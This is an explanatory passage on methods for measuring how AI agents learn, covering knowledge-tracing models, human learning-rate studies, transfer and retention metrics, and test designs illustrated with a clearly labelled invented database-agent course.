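The additive factors model doesn't divide learners into those who know a skill and those who don't. It assumes that the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise in a straight line with practice. For a task that needs one skill, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β + γ·n

where θ is the learner's general level, β is the easiness of the skill, γ is its learning rate and n is the number of earlier opportunities. Suppose θ + β is −0.4 and γ is 0.3. The chance of a right answer is then 40% at the start, 75% after five opportunities and 93% after ten.

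The basic model counts opportunities regardless of whether the learner answered correctly. A variant called performance factors analysis counts successes and failures separately, which suits a course that gives hints only after failures. According to Deonovic and colleagues, models in this family predicted answers better than Bayesian knowledge tracing on all five datasets in a 2015 comparison.

For a task that needs several skills, the model adds up their contributions, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That assumption is wrong for database questions, because knowing the price rule doesn't help an agent that queries the wrong table. If an agent applies three necessary rules with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and its mistakes are independent, it will get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 24% of such questions right. Scoring each skill separately avoids this assumption.

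Deep knowledge tracing replaces these formulas with a neural network. The network learns from many students' records to predict a student's next answer from the sequence of earlier ones. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) explains that the network's internal state represents the student's knowledge, and that the network learns relations between skills without anyone specifying them. It could learn, for instance, that students who manage fractions soon manage percentages.

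Deep knowledge tracing has predicted answers better than Bayesian knowledge tracing, according to *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026), but its models are more complex. No single number in the network's internal state represents knowledge of the price rule, and *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* points out that such networks don't explicitly model improvement with practice, so a tester can't read a learning rate from them. The networks' advantage in accuracy may also be small. On seven of eight datasets, the extended versions of Bayesian knowledge tracing in *Supercharging BKT* came within 0.04 of the best models on AUC, the chance that a model rates a random right answer as likelier to be correct than a random wrong one.

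The network also needs much more data than a typical AI test produces. Worden and colleagues' dataset has 1.7 million answers from 5,000 pupils, whereas 50 runs of the garden-tool course produce 2,000 answers. Language models don't yet look like a good substitute for the network. Worden and colleagues asked four open models from 2024 and 2025 to predict whether pupils would answer correctly, and the best was only five percentage points more accurate than predicting "correct" every time.

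### Whether people learn at similar rates

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) fitted a version of the additive factors model that gives each student a separate starting level and learning rate. They fitted it to 1.3 million observations of nearly 7,000 human learners in 27 datasets, from elementary-school fractions to college physics. The typical student started at about 65% correct and improved by 0.09 log-odds per opportunity, or about two percentage points at that level. Students typically needed about seven opportunities to reach 80%.

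Students differed greatly in initial knowledge. A student at the 25th percentile needed about 13 opportunities to reach 80%, while one at the 75th needed about 4. Learning rates hardly differed, with an interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of only 0.018 log-odds. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate needed about 8 and 7 opportunities. Koedinger and colleagues concluded that gaps in achievement come mostly from differences in the opportunity to learn.

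*Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) found the same pattern in 821,890 observations of over 15,000 students working on six topics in the mathematics tutor MATHia. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found it in more than 612,000 interactions with a college chemistry course. But Simpson and colleagues had doubts about the statistical model because its estimates of the overall starting level were surprisingly uncertain. They expected learning rates to vary more in lessons that give every student the same number of opportunities.

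Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that the learning rates aren't very similar, since students at the 75th percentile learn about twice as fast in log-odds as those at the 25th. The medians above imply a ratio closer to 1.2, so this objection depends on how one summarizes the data.

Skycak also objects that the students had already read a text or heard a lecture before the practice questions, and the model treats whatever they learned from it as initial knowledge. Suppose student A starts practice at 75% and reaches 80% after 3 or 4 questions, while student B starts at 55% and needs 13. Their learning rates are 0.08 and 0.09 log-odds per question. If both knew equally little before the lecture, A learned much faster, but nearly all of the difference appears in the model as A's higher starting level.

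The same error is easy to make with an AI agent, which may learn most of a manual before answering the first question. In the garden-tool course, the agent can also run 15 queries before its first answer. A tester should therefore measure the agent's level before it sees any material and again at the start of practice.

### How the length of the records changes the result

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted Koedinger and colleagues' model to 26 of the 27 datasets. Some students had practised a skill only a few times and others hundreds of times. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, on 20 datasets, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in initial knowledge barely changed. The median learning rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126.

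A likely reason is that the model fits a straight line to a curve that flattens. A student who improves from 50% to 90% over ten opportunities and stays at 90% for the next 40 gains an average of 0.22 log-odds per opportunity over the first ten, but only 0.04 over all 50. Fast and slow learners can therefore look alike in long records, because both have spent most of their time on the flat part. Long records also often come from students who were struggling, because many tutors stop giving a student questions on a skill once the student has mastered it.

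Lee and colleagues show that a learning rate means little unless it is reported with the range of practice it was measured over. They don't conclude that students learn at very different rates. Their shorter records give another estimate from the same imperfect model, and there is no particular reason to think that estimate is the true one.

In a test with tens of tasks, the number of opportunities included in the fit could easily determine the result. If one agent gets 10 opportunities and another gets 40, the second may seem to learn more slowly only because it had time to level off. Comparisons should use the same number of opportunities for every system and repeat the fit with fewer to check whether the ranking changes.

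Short tests are also imprecise. If a system gets about two-thirds of its answers right, a single run with 20 opportunities gives a learning rate with a standard error of about 0.08 log-odds, nearly as large as the typical human rate. With 8 opportunities, as for cancelled orders in the first half of the garden-tool course, the standard error is 0.33. A tester would need about 170 runs of each agent, with 20 opportunities per run, to detect a difference of 0.018 between two agents, which is the gap between Koedinger and colleagues' quartiles. Finding similar rates after one run of each agent would therefore be very weak evidence that they learn equally fast.

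### Measuring guesses and slips directly

Researchers have to infer a human student's guess and slip rates from a series of answers during which the student may be learning. *Learning by Doing* (2026) notes that a frozen copy of an AI system can answer many times without changing, because every run starts from the same weights and prompt.

To estimate the guess rate for the price rule, the tester gives 100 different price questions to wiped copies and counts the right answers. To estimate the slip rate, the tester puts the rule in the agent's notes, asks 100 more questions and counts the wrong answers. A guess rate near 0.20 would have a standard error of 0.04, and a slip rate near 0.10 would have a standard error of 0.03. With both rates measured, the tester has only L₀ and T left to estimate, which removes the trade-off between guessing and initial knowledge in Beck and Chang's example.

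Both measurements can go wrong. If a wiped copy is allowed to explore the database, it can work out the price rule on the spot instead of guessing it. Disallowing exploratory queries would prevent this. The tester's note may be clearer than anything the agent would write, which would make the measured slip rate too low. Notes from earlier runs in which the agent found the rule by itself are better.

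The tester can also test a single copy during the course by saving it after a question and sampling answers from the saved version. With a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.10, a copy should get about 1.6 of 8 price questions right if it lacks the rule and 7.2 if it has it. If the tester concludes that a copy has the rule when it gets five or more right, that conclusion would be wrong only about 1% of the time in either case. The single right answer in the worked example raised the probability of having the rule only to 0.53.

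A few runs of a task are not enough to show whether a system has acquired a skill if its success rates are unknown. *Learning on the Job* (2026) ran agents with frozen weights four times on each task, both with and without a store of earlier lessons. Without the store, Claude Sonnet 5 solved eight of tasks 55 to 78 at least once, but only one of them in all four runs. It solved task 75 in one of four runs without the store and three of four with it, so a single run under each condition could have shown an improvement, no change or a decline. Four failures in four runs also prove little, because a system that succeeds half the time will fail all four about 6% of the time.

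*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a benchmark suited to tracing which skills a system has acquired. It uses 25 visual puzzles, each with its own hidden rule for turning one grid of colours into another. A program generates new examples of each rule, so every puzzle returns eight times without repeating an answer. The learner is then frozen and plays four new examples of each puzzle four times, which gives 16 results per rule. These results are compared with those from stateless runs.

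Their results also show that a falling penalty isn't proof of a new skill. Learners are penalized for wrong answers and for demonstrations of the rule. A simple program that stored each puzzle's demonstrations and showed them again without penalty reduced penalties on familiar puzzles by 37% with one model and 44% with another, though the model may have been working out the rule from scratch each time.

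### Assumptions that fail for AI systems

All-or-none mastery is a reasonable assumption for some of what an agent learns. For example, its notes either contain the table code for Hull or they don't. The assumption is less suitable for a skill such as planning an efficient query, which an agent may perform a little better each week. Repeated sampling can test the assumption. If a skill is all-or-none, saved copies of the agent should have success rates near either G or 1 − S, and many rates in between would count against it.

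The standard version of Bayesian knowledge tracing also assumes that learners never forget, which can produce very misleading results when the material changes. Suppose an agent uses the right table on the first 20 garden-tool questions. The company then renames its tables, and the agent fails every question after that. With the parameters from the worked example, the estimated probability that the agent knows the table names would stay above one half until it had failed 17 times in a row. Some versions add a probability of forgetting at each step. If that probability is 5%, the estimate would drop that far after two failures. When the tester knows about the change, it is simpler to treat the new names as a new skill.

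Researchers designed the skill lists in mathematics tutors for human learners. A child may need separate practice for adding and subtracting fractions, but a language model may do both from the start and still fail on a file format a clerk would find easy. The tutors' models of learners also treat skills as independent. But an agent that prints ten rows from a table may discover the date format and the status codes at once, so learning one predicts learning the other.

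Both models also lack a term for the teaching itself, an omission that Deonovic and colleagues criticize. A learning probability estimated in one course therefore applies only to that course's teacher and hints.

### Studies of AI learners

Few studies seem to have fitted such models to AI learners. Weitekamp and colleagues plotted language models' errors against opportunities to practice each skill, but averaged the curves over all skills. BEAGLE uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to decide what its simulated student should appear to know, not to measure what an AI system has learned.

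The closest example is Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What to Practice Next?*. They estimated a changing profile of several abilities from an agent's successes and failures at simulated household and shopping tasks. If s is the list of abilities, a is how much a task depends on each one and d is its difficulty, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s − d))

After each task, the method updates the profile and chooses the next task, favouring those likely to improve the weakest abilities. In all six combinations of task set and learning method, agents that practised this way did better on new tasks than agents that practised randomly chosen tasks, by 0.9 to 13.2 percentage points.

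This suggests that the profile contains useful information, but not that it correctly identifies what the agents learned. Zhang and colleagues warn that a change in the estimated profile doesn't directly measure a change in skill. The abilities have no names because the method finds them from patterns in the results. Like the additive factors model, the formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another.

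Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, traced something simpler, the reliability of written instructions that an agent keeps and reuses. After s successes in n uses, their estimate of the success rate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After one success in one use, the cautious estimate is 67%, while the raw success rate is 100%. The cautious estimate provably has a smaller expected squared error than the raw rate unless the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. For any number of uses, it is better when the true rate is between about 15% and 85%.

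Wu and colleagues tested agents on 40 financial tasks, comparing those that revised their instructions using this cautious estimate with those that used the raw success rate. With the team's own agent software, the cautious version solved 28 tasks with each of two models, while the raw version solved 15 and 18. With other software, the cautious version solved 21 and 26, and the raw version solved 21 and 23. The large difference with the team's own software is partly due to runs that stopped before producing a valid answer. The formula is useful for any skill with few observations, but it assumes a constant success rate, so it can't describe learning.

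### Tracing the garden-tool agent

For the garden-tool course, a tester could combine these methods as follows:

1. Score each skill separately on every question, using the agent's query and its answer.
2. Write short test questions that each need one skill, supply the other three rules and allow no exploratory queries.
3. Measure the guess rate with wiped copies and the slip rate with copies whose notes contain the rule.
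4. Run 50 copies through the course and save each one after questions 5, 10, 20 and 25.
5. Ask every saved copy 8 test questions per skill, erasing its memory of each question before the next.
6. Fit Bayesian knowledge tracing and the additive factors model to 40 of the copies, and compare how well they predict the course answers of the other 10.

The fifth step takes 50 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 6,400 short questions, more than three times the number in the course. Testing only 10 of the copies would cut this to 1,280. The table uses invented results to show how many of the 50 copies have each skill.

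| Skill | After question 5 | After question 10 | After question 20 | After question 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table names (new ones after question 20) | 48 | 50 | 50 | 31 |
| Prices | 16 | 28 | 41 | 43 |
| Dates | 23 | 36 | 46 | 48 |
| Cancelled orders | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

After 12 opportunities, 9 of the 50 copies still lacked the price rule. If no copy knew it at the start, the learning probability is 1 − (9/50)^(1/12) ≈ 0.13 per opportunity. For cancelled orders, 45 copies still lacked the rule after 8 opportunities, so the same calculation gives 1 − (45/50)^(1/8) ≈ 0.013, about a tenth of the rate for prices. The tester can then read the notes of those 45 copies to see whether they never recorded the rule, or recorded it and didn't use it.

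## Testing transfer and retention

In the invented results above, 46 of the 50 copies of the garden-tool agent knew after question 20 that the database stores dates as counts of days. These results don't show whether that knowledge would help with another company's database (transfer) or whether the agent would still have it after a new session or another job (retention).

Suppose the company's owner also sells pet food and keeps those orders in a second database, built with the same software. Both databases use the same date format and mark cancelled orders with status 3. But the second database has different table names, and it stores Hull's prices in pence and Bristol's in pounds.

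### Shared elements

Many nineteenth-century teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin trained the mind in general. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea by having people practise narrow tasks, such as estimating the areas of rectangles, and then try similar ones. Practice helped much less with new sizes and shapes than with familiar ones. They concluded that learning one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements.

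Mark Singley and John Anderson gave a more exact account of these elements in their 1989 book *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*. They described a skill as a set of if-then rules and predicted transfer between two tasks from the rules the tasks share. People who had learned one line-by-line text editor learned another with little extra practice, because they planned their edits in much the same way in both. Their experience helped less when they moved to a full-screen editor.

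For the pet-food database, this theory predicts that the garden-tool course will help with dates and cancelled orders but not with table names. The course may make the agent worse at handling prices if it keeps dividing Bristol's prices by 100. The tester should write these predictions down before the test, because anyone can find a shared element after seeing transfer. If the agent also finds the new tables faster than a wiped copy does, it has learned something broader than the four rules, perhaps the habit of listing all the tables first.

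### Savings and their cost

One measure of transfer is how much practice the earlier lesson saves. If a learner needs U opportunities to master a skill untaught, and T opportunities after related teaching, then

savings = (U − T) / U

Suppose wiped copies need 12 opportunities to master dates in the pet-food database, while copies that have taken the garden-tool course need 5. The savings, (U − T)/U, are (12 − 5)/12 ≈ 58%. Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same formula in 1885 to measure retention, where U was the effort of learning a list of syllables and T was the effort of relearning it later.

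The tester has to define mastery in advance, for example as 7 right answers out of 8 on a saved copy. If some copies never reach mastery, the median number of opportunities is safer than the mean, because calculating the mean requires inventing a number for those copies.

Savings leave out the cost of the earlier lesson. Researchers who study flight simulators have to count it, since an hour in a simulator is worthwhile only if it replaces enough time in an aircraft. In the early 1970s Stanley Roscoe proposed the transfer-effectiveness ratio, which divides the practice saved by the practice spent on the earlier lesson, X:

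ratio = (U − T) / X

The full garden-tool course has 20 questions that involve dates, so the ratio is 7/20 = 0.35. The table adds two shorter versions of the course, again with invented results.

| Date questions in the garden-tool course | Needed for pet food afterwards | Savings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – | – |
| 4 | 9 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 6 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 5 | 58% | 0.35 |

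The longest course has the highest savings and the lowest ratio, because its last ten date questions saved only one question in the later lesson. If every question costs the same, a ratio below 1 means that someone who cares only about pet food should teach it directly. A ratio below 1 can still save money when the earlier lesson is cheaper than the later one. For example, if a simulator hour costs a fifth as much as a flying hour, any ratio above 0.2 saves money. The same reasoning applies to an agent that practises against an automatic grader before a human supervisor starts correcting it.

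A count of opportunities can miss some forms of transfer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research tasks and measures how earlier tasks change an agent's starting point, exploration and final result. An agent's notes might improve its first attempt at a task but not its final result, because they steer it towards the approach that worked last time.

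### Forward and backward transfer

Machine-learning researchers mostly use a pair of measures from *Gradient Episodic Memory*, a 2017 paper by David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato. A system takes a series of courses, and after each one the tester measures its score on all of them, including those still to come. Let R(i, j) be the score on subject j after course i, b(j) the untaught score on subject j, and N the number of courses. Then

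forward transfer = average of R(j − 1, j) − b(j), for j = 2 to N

backward transfer = average of R(N, j) − R(j, j), for j = 1 to N − 1

Forward transfer is the head start that earlier courses give on a subject the system hasn't yet studied. Backward transfer is the change in the score on an old subject between the end of its course and the end of the series. It is usually negative, and then it measures forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured the baseline score, b(j), on a network with random weights. For a language model, the matching baseline is the score of a wiped copy.

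Suppose the agent studies garden tools, then pet food, and then the database of a bookshop.

| When the tester measures | Garden tools | Pet food | Bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| After garden tools | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| After pet food | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After the bookshop | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Forward transfer is the average of 0.45 − 0.25 and 0.50 − 0.35, which is 0.175. Backward transfer is the average of 0.50 − 0.70 and 0.70 − 0.75, which is −0.125.

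A system that learns nothing scores zero on backward transfer because it has nothing to forget, and that looks better than this agent's −0.125. Forward transfer measures the score before any practice on the new subject, so it does not detect when a system starts no higher but learns faster, which savings would show. The averages can also hide opposite effects on different skills. For example, the pet-food score of 0.45 could combine a large benefit on dates with real damage on prices, which only a separate score for each skill would show.

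*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) arranges programming problems into sequences and proposes measures of forward transfer, forgetting, stability and plasticity for coding agents. It scores each problem as solved or not. Asawa and colleagues point out that this score is saturated, so it leaves too little room for improvement to test transfer.

### Task streams built for reuse

In most series of tasks, nobody knows how much one task ought to help with another, so a transfer score near zero is hard to interpret. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, therefore built two kinds of task stream. In a compositional stream, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or ways of working that later tasks can reuse. A naive stream does not guarantee reusable material. The tasks cover coding, deep research and language reasoning. The coding problems come from test sets in which a harder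 problem builds on the solution to a simpler one.

The same memory systems scored very differently on the two streams. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)* lists the coding results. An agent with no memory between tasks got 44.8% on both streams, so neither was simply easier. All seven memory systems scored lower than that on the naive stream, between 35.4% and 44.5%. On the compositional stream they ranged from 39.6% to 66.7%, and four of the seven beat the agent with no memory.

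A tester who used only the naive stream would have picked AWM, the memory system that scored highest there but lowest on the compositional stream. ExpRAG scored 39.6% on the naive stream and 62.5% on the compositional one. Mem0 scored 43.8% on both, which suggests that it carried over little that helped with later problems.

The compositional scores come from favourable conditions, since the designers made sure that something useful came earlier. They don't show that the agents learned anything general. Shu and colleagues also tested agents on coding problems held out from the streams, and the best score was 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one. This small difference suggests the agents had mainly stored pieces for particular later problems. Shu and colleagues report that gains on naive streams and held-out problems are often limited, and that memory sometimes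 lowers the score. An agent's real work probably falls between the two streams, so a tester should run both and include an agent without memory in each.

In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent completes two basic tasks and then attempts an advanced task related to both. Comparing its success on the advanced task with that of an agent that skipped the learning phase measures whether it can combine what it learned.

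### Transfer across a profession's tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* connects its tasks more loosely, like those in an office job. Each of its five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) has 100 tasks that run from easy to hard. The finance tasks, for example, progress from basic calculation to market analysis, then to strategic decisions. A language model labelled the skills each task requires and judged which tasks should help with which others. Human reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of a sample of 400 such judgments.

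In the sequential condition, the agent keeps its context, gets feedback after each task and may write or revise reusable instructions, called skills. In the independent condition, it loses all of that before every task. For GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, working in sequence raised the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The average improvement was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 16% of the independent score. The improvement varied widely by field. Among tasks where both conditions produced a valid answer, scores rose by 0.149 in healthcare but only 0.052 in mathematics.

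Adding written skills to context and feedback did not raise the average score. In a further comparison with two models and three fields, the independent runs scored 0.469, runs that kept only context and feedback scored 0.585, and runs that also maintained skills scored 0.582. The written skills helped on tasks that require an exact answer, but scores on tasks that a judge marks against set criteria were mostly higher without them. Guan, Wang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, think written skills make an agent reliable at fixed procedures but may tie it too closely to earlier solutions. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, so the number of skills in an agent's files is a poor measure of what it has learned.

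These gains may come partly from learning which answer format the grader accepts. GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.321 to 0.857 on healthcare tasks that require an exact match, but only from 0.396 to 0.521 on those scored by a judge. A correct answer in the wrong format scores zero under exact matching, and one round of feedback could fix the format for all later tasks. Format can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 improved more on the judged healthcare tasks (by 0.234) than on the exact-match ones (by 0.179). A tester could measure how much format matters by giving the independent runs a short note describing the required format.

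The experiment also didn't test a shuffled stream of tasks. Within any window of five tasks, the preceding tasks covered 25.7% of the skills a task needed, compared with 20.4% in a random order. The careful ordering therefore made the tasks only slightly more connected, and the agents might have improved nearly as much without it.

### Delays, new sessions and interference

A retention test needs a baseline as much as a transfer test does. The share of learning that survives is

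retained share = (later score − untaught score) / (score at the end of the course − untaught score)

The garden-tool agent scored 0.70 at the end of its course, and wiped copies scored 0.30. If the agent scores 0.62 in a new session, it has retained 0.32 of the 0.40 it gained over the wiped copies, or 80% of what it learned. Dividing 0.62 by 0.70 would give 89%, but that counts ability the agent had before the course as retained learning.

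A delay affects software only if something changes the system in the meantime. Some products summarize their notes in the background or delete entries that nobody has used lately, and a provider may replace the model. *AgentMemoryBench*, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, addresses this problem, because tests that treat memory as fixed can't detect such restructuring and forgetting. A tester can freeze one copy of the agent, leave another running for two weeks and then give both the same questions. Any difference beyond chance must come from those background processes.

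A new-session test removes the earlier conversation and leaves only what the system stored. Without such a test, an agent can do well on a memory test by rereading the conversation. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that an agent never has to rely on longer-term memory when the full history fits in its context window. It therefore uses tasks in which the agent has to obey constraints set in earlier sessions, such as which parts are compatible, without being told them again.

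An interference test has the system learn something else in between, preferably something that conflicts with the original lesson. The pet-food course conflicts with it by reversing the rule about Hull and Bristol. In the earlier table, this course lowered the garden-tool score from 0.70 to 0.50, so the agent retained only half of what it had learned. Some of that loss may not come from the conflict, so another copy of the agent should spend as long on an unrelated course, such as one about staff rotas. If that copy scores 0.60, half of the loss comes from new sessions and fuller notes, and half from the contradictory rules.

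Old knowledge can also interfere with learning something new. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and call the loss of old knowledge retroactive interference. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts interference tests from research on human memory for AI agents. It also covers misinformation, where a false account arrives after the original lesson. For example, a colleague might mistakenly tell a database agent that Bristol has switched to pounds.

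### Instructions spread over many sessions

An agent may store a lesson and still fail to use it without a reminder. Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tools to Teammates* with MemoryCode, a set of 360 invented conversation histories between a mentor and a new employee. The mentor teaches simple programming conventions, such as starting every function name with "g_", amid talk of remote work and other office matters. Later the mentor may change the prefix to "h_". The model must then write code, such as a function that merges two sorted lists, from a request that doesn't mention the convention.

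The test uses 51 coding conventions, 16 of which can change, some up to eight times. It includes 30 histories at each of twelve lengths, from 1 to 100 sessions. A simple program checks only whether the code follows the convention, so the model's general programming ability hardly affects the score. Without the instructions, models followed the conventions less than 1% of the time, so the scores need almost no correction for prior knowledge.

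The larger models followed a single instruction at least about 90% of the time when they saw it by itself, and they also did well with one full session. GPT-4o's accuracy was 67% lower with its entire history than with the instruction alone.

Rakotonirina and colleagues put all the sessions into a single input, and even the longest history, at 63,000 tokens (pieces of words), fitted into every model's context window, so the models still had access to every instruction. MemoryCode therefore tests whether a model uses the information in its context, and a true new-session test would be harder. The overall score also doesn't distinguish between overlooking a convention and following an outdated version of it. Histories of more than 15 sessions contained about 42 instructions on average, of which about 17 were updates. Scoring unchanged conventions separately would show how much of the problem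 was updating.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 67% is weak evidence about current models, but the test design is still useful. In an equivalent test for the garden-tool course, an examiner would ask one copy of the system for Bristol's spade revenue without mentioning pence, then ask another copy how Bristol stores its prices. If the second copy answers correctly but the first gets the revenue wrong, the system has retained the rule but doesn't apply it.

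### What a longer context preserves

With a larger context window, the software doesn't need to replace as much older material with a summary. In the *EdgeBench* comparison mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.8's lead with the million-token window was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve.

The researchers attribute this to better retention, which is probably part of the explanation. But the larger window's lead shrank by about a quarter. If the smaller window's only disadvantage were a steady loss of knowledge, one might expect the lead to grow as the agent had more to lose. The agent with the smaller window may have rediscovered what it lost, or saved the important parts in files. The leading agent may also have been running out of easy improvements. EdgeBench reports the best score so far, so forgetting can slow an agent's progress but cannot lower its score, and this measure may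 understate the harm from forgetting.

A larger window also lets an agent look at more material at once, such as several long program files, which helps even when there is nothing old to remember. To isolate retention, a tester could save an agent after six hours and make two copies, one with its context replaced by a summary and one with its context intact. The tester would then ask both copies what the agent found in the first hour.

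### Stability and plasticity

A system that never changes its notes will keep old lessons but fail to learn new ones, while a system that rewrites its notes after every task may learn new lessons but lose old ones. Researchers call the ability to keep and reuse old knowledge *stability* and the ability to take in new knowledge *plasticity*. Asawa and colleagues divide the normalized gain on Continual Learning Bench into a stability part and a plasticity part.

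Their tasks consist of several variants, such as different poker opponents or the database before and after its changes. On the first question of a variant, the system has only its earlier experience to go on, so any gain there counts towards stability. Gain on the later questions of the variant counts towards plasticity. If H is the room for improvement above the stateless score, f₁ the fraction of questions that come first in their variant, and f₂ the fraction that come later, then

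stability = f₁ × (average gain on first questions) / H

plasticity = f₂ × (average gain on later questions) / H

and the two add up to the normalized gain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability. More of the same model's gain came from plasticity when it had its full history or ran in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same variant.

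The division depends on where a question comes in the schedule, which may not match the cause of the error. In the task about survival rates for a fictional disease, one agent reached the fifteenth dataset and had to estimate rates for 28 groups of patients that the dataset didn't describe. Earlier studies had covered the relevant measurements, but the agent dismissed these groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and submitted the same three numbers for all 28. Asawa and colleagues present this as a failure of plasticity, although the agent's mistake was failing to use what it had already learned.

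The example of poor stability is clearer. An agent in the sales task twice let the latest result outweigh everything it had seen before. It first decided that it had forecast too many king-size beds for New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round of feedback, it decided it had forecast too few and predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same bed.

The poker task includes a more direct test of retention. The agent plays 20 hands against an opponent who calls every bet, 30 against an aggressive one, and then 10 against the first opponent again. The aggressive opponent also returns for the last 25 of the 120 hands. If the agent adapts faster at the second meeting, the tester can calculate savings as Ebbinghaus did. There was often little to retain, because five of the twelve systems won less with their memory than without it.

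### When remembering does harm

After question 20 of the garden-tool course, the database tables get new names. Suppose 20 of 50 wiped copies answer question 21 correctly, but only 10 of 50 copies with their notes do. The other 40 copies with notes use up queries on the old names or take the error messages to mean that the database is down. The gain on question 21 is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20.

Only questions 1 and 21 come first in their variant. Nobody has any experience at question 1, so the gain there is zero and the average of the two is −0.10. With the earlier figures for the whole course, a normalized gain of 35.7% and room for improvement of 0.70,

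stability = (2/40) × (−0.10)/0.70 ≈ −0.7%

plasticity = 35.7% + 0.7% = 36.4%

The notes halved the agent's chance of answering question 21 correctly. The stability figure makes this harm look trivial, mainly because first questions are only 5% of the course. A tester should therefore publish the unweighted gain at each change alongside the two shares.

Because the system can be copied, the tester can run a more informative test. Before question 21, the tester deletes the old table names from the notes of 50 more copies and leaves the other rules in place.

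| Notes before question 21 | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Blank | 20 |
| Complete | 10 |
| Complete except for the old table names | 30 |

The agent got 10 more answers right because it remembered rules that still apply, and 20 fewer because it remembered the old names. Its retention was excellent, and it would have scored very well on an archived copy of the original database.

An ordinary retention test would therefore reward an agent for keeping the old names and count deleting them as forgetting. The ideal agent would keep them with a note that they stopped working at question 21, in case someone asks about an old report. To reward that, the tester should ask some questions about the current database and others about the archived one, and specify which database each question is about.

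Stale knowledge probably does more harm in the database that Asawa and colleagues used, where some queries based on old notes return plausible numbers instead of errors.

### A test schedule that doesn't teach

An agent can learn from test questions which facts matter, and it may learn a rule it lacked from its own queries. In the schedule below, the tester therefore tests only saved copies of the garden-tool agent and deletes them afterwards.

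| When the tester copies the agent | What the copy does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | New questions on both databases | Untaught level |
| After question 20 | New questions with the old tables | Learning |
| After question 20 | Question 21, with and without the old names in its notes | Harm from stale rules |
| After question 40 | New questions with the new tables, in the same session | Learning |
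| After question 40 | The same questions in a new session | Retention |
| After question 40 | First attempts at pet-food questions | Forward transfer |
| After question 40 | The whole pet-food course | Savings |
| After the pet-food course | Garden-tool questions in a new session | Retention after interference, and backward transfer |
| After an unrelated course of equal length | The same garden-tool questions | Loss without conflicting rules |

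With ten agents and 20 questions in each test, every score would be based on 200 answers. The standard error would be at most 0.035 if the answers were independent. It would be somewhat larger because one bad note can cause an agent to get many answers wrong.

Each test question should go to a fresh copy of the agent, restored from the same saved state, so that one answer can't help with the next. The copies should get no hints or scores. They should be allowed to make exploratory queries on only half of the questions. The half without queries measures what the agent already knows, and the other half measures how well it would do at work. An agent that fails without queries but succeeds with them has probably relearned the rule during the test.

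Deleting a copy erases only what the copy itself contains. If the copy can write to a folder or an online memory that the original also reads, or if it leaves traces in the database such as saved queries, information from the test will leak into the course. To check for leaks, the tester can run ten more agents through the course without any tests. Their scores on the last few course questions should match those of the tested agents, apart from chance variation. This comparison would also show whether saving and restoring an agent drops part of its context.

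If a company doesn't let outsiders copy its system, a tester can open a separate account for every test, teach each account the same course up to the right point, test it once and never use it again. This is much more expensive because the teaching has to be repeated for every row of the table. Researchers use the same method with people to keep one test from influencing the next, but accounts have the advantage of all starting out alike.

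## Comparing AI learners with people

A company that has measured the garden-tool agent's gain will probably want to know whether a person would have learned the job faster. The answer depends on the unit used to measure learning speed. In the invented example below, a newly hired analyst and the agent each study the database until they can answer 8 out of 10 new questions correctly.

| What the tester counts | Analyst | Agent |
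|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | 10 | 25 |
| Words read | 15,000 | 900,000 |
| Hours | 8 | 1.5 |
| Cost | $320 | $30 |

The analyst needed fewer than half as many questions as the agent and a sixtieth of the words, but the agent took less than a fifth of the time and cost less than a tenth as much. A tester who reported only one row could make either look like the faster learner.

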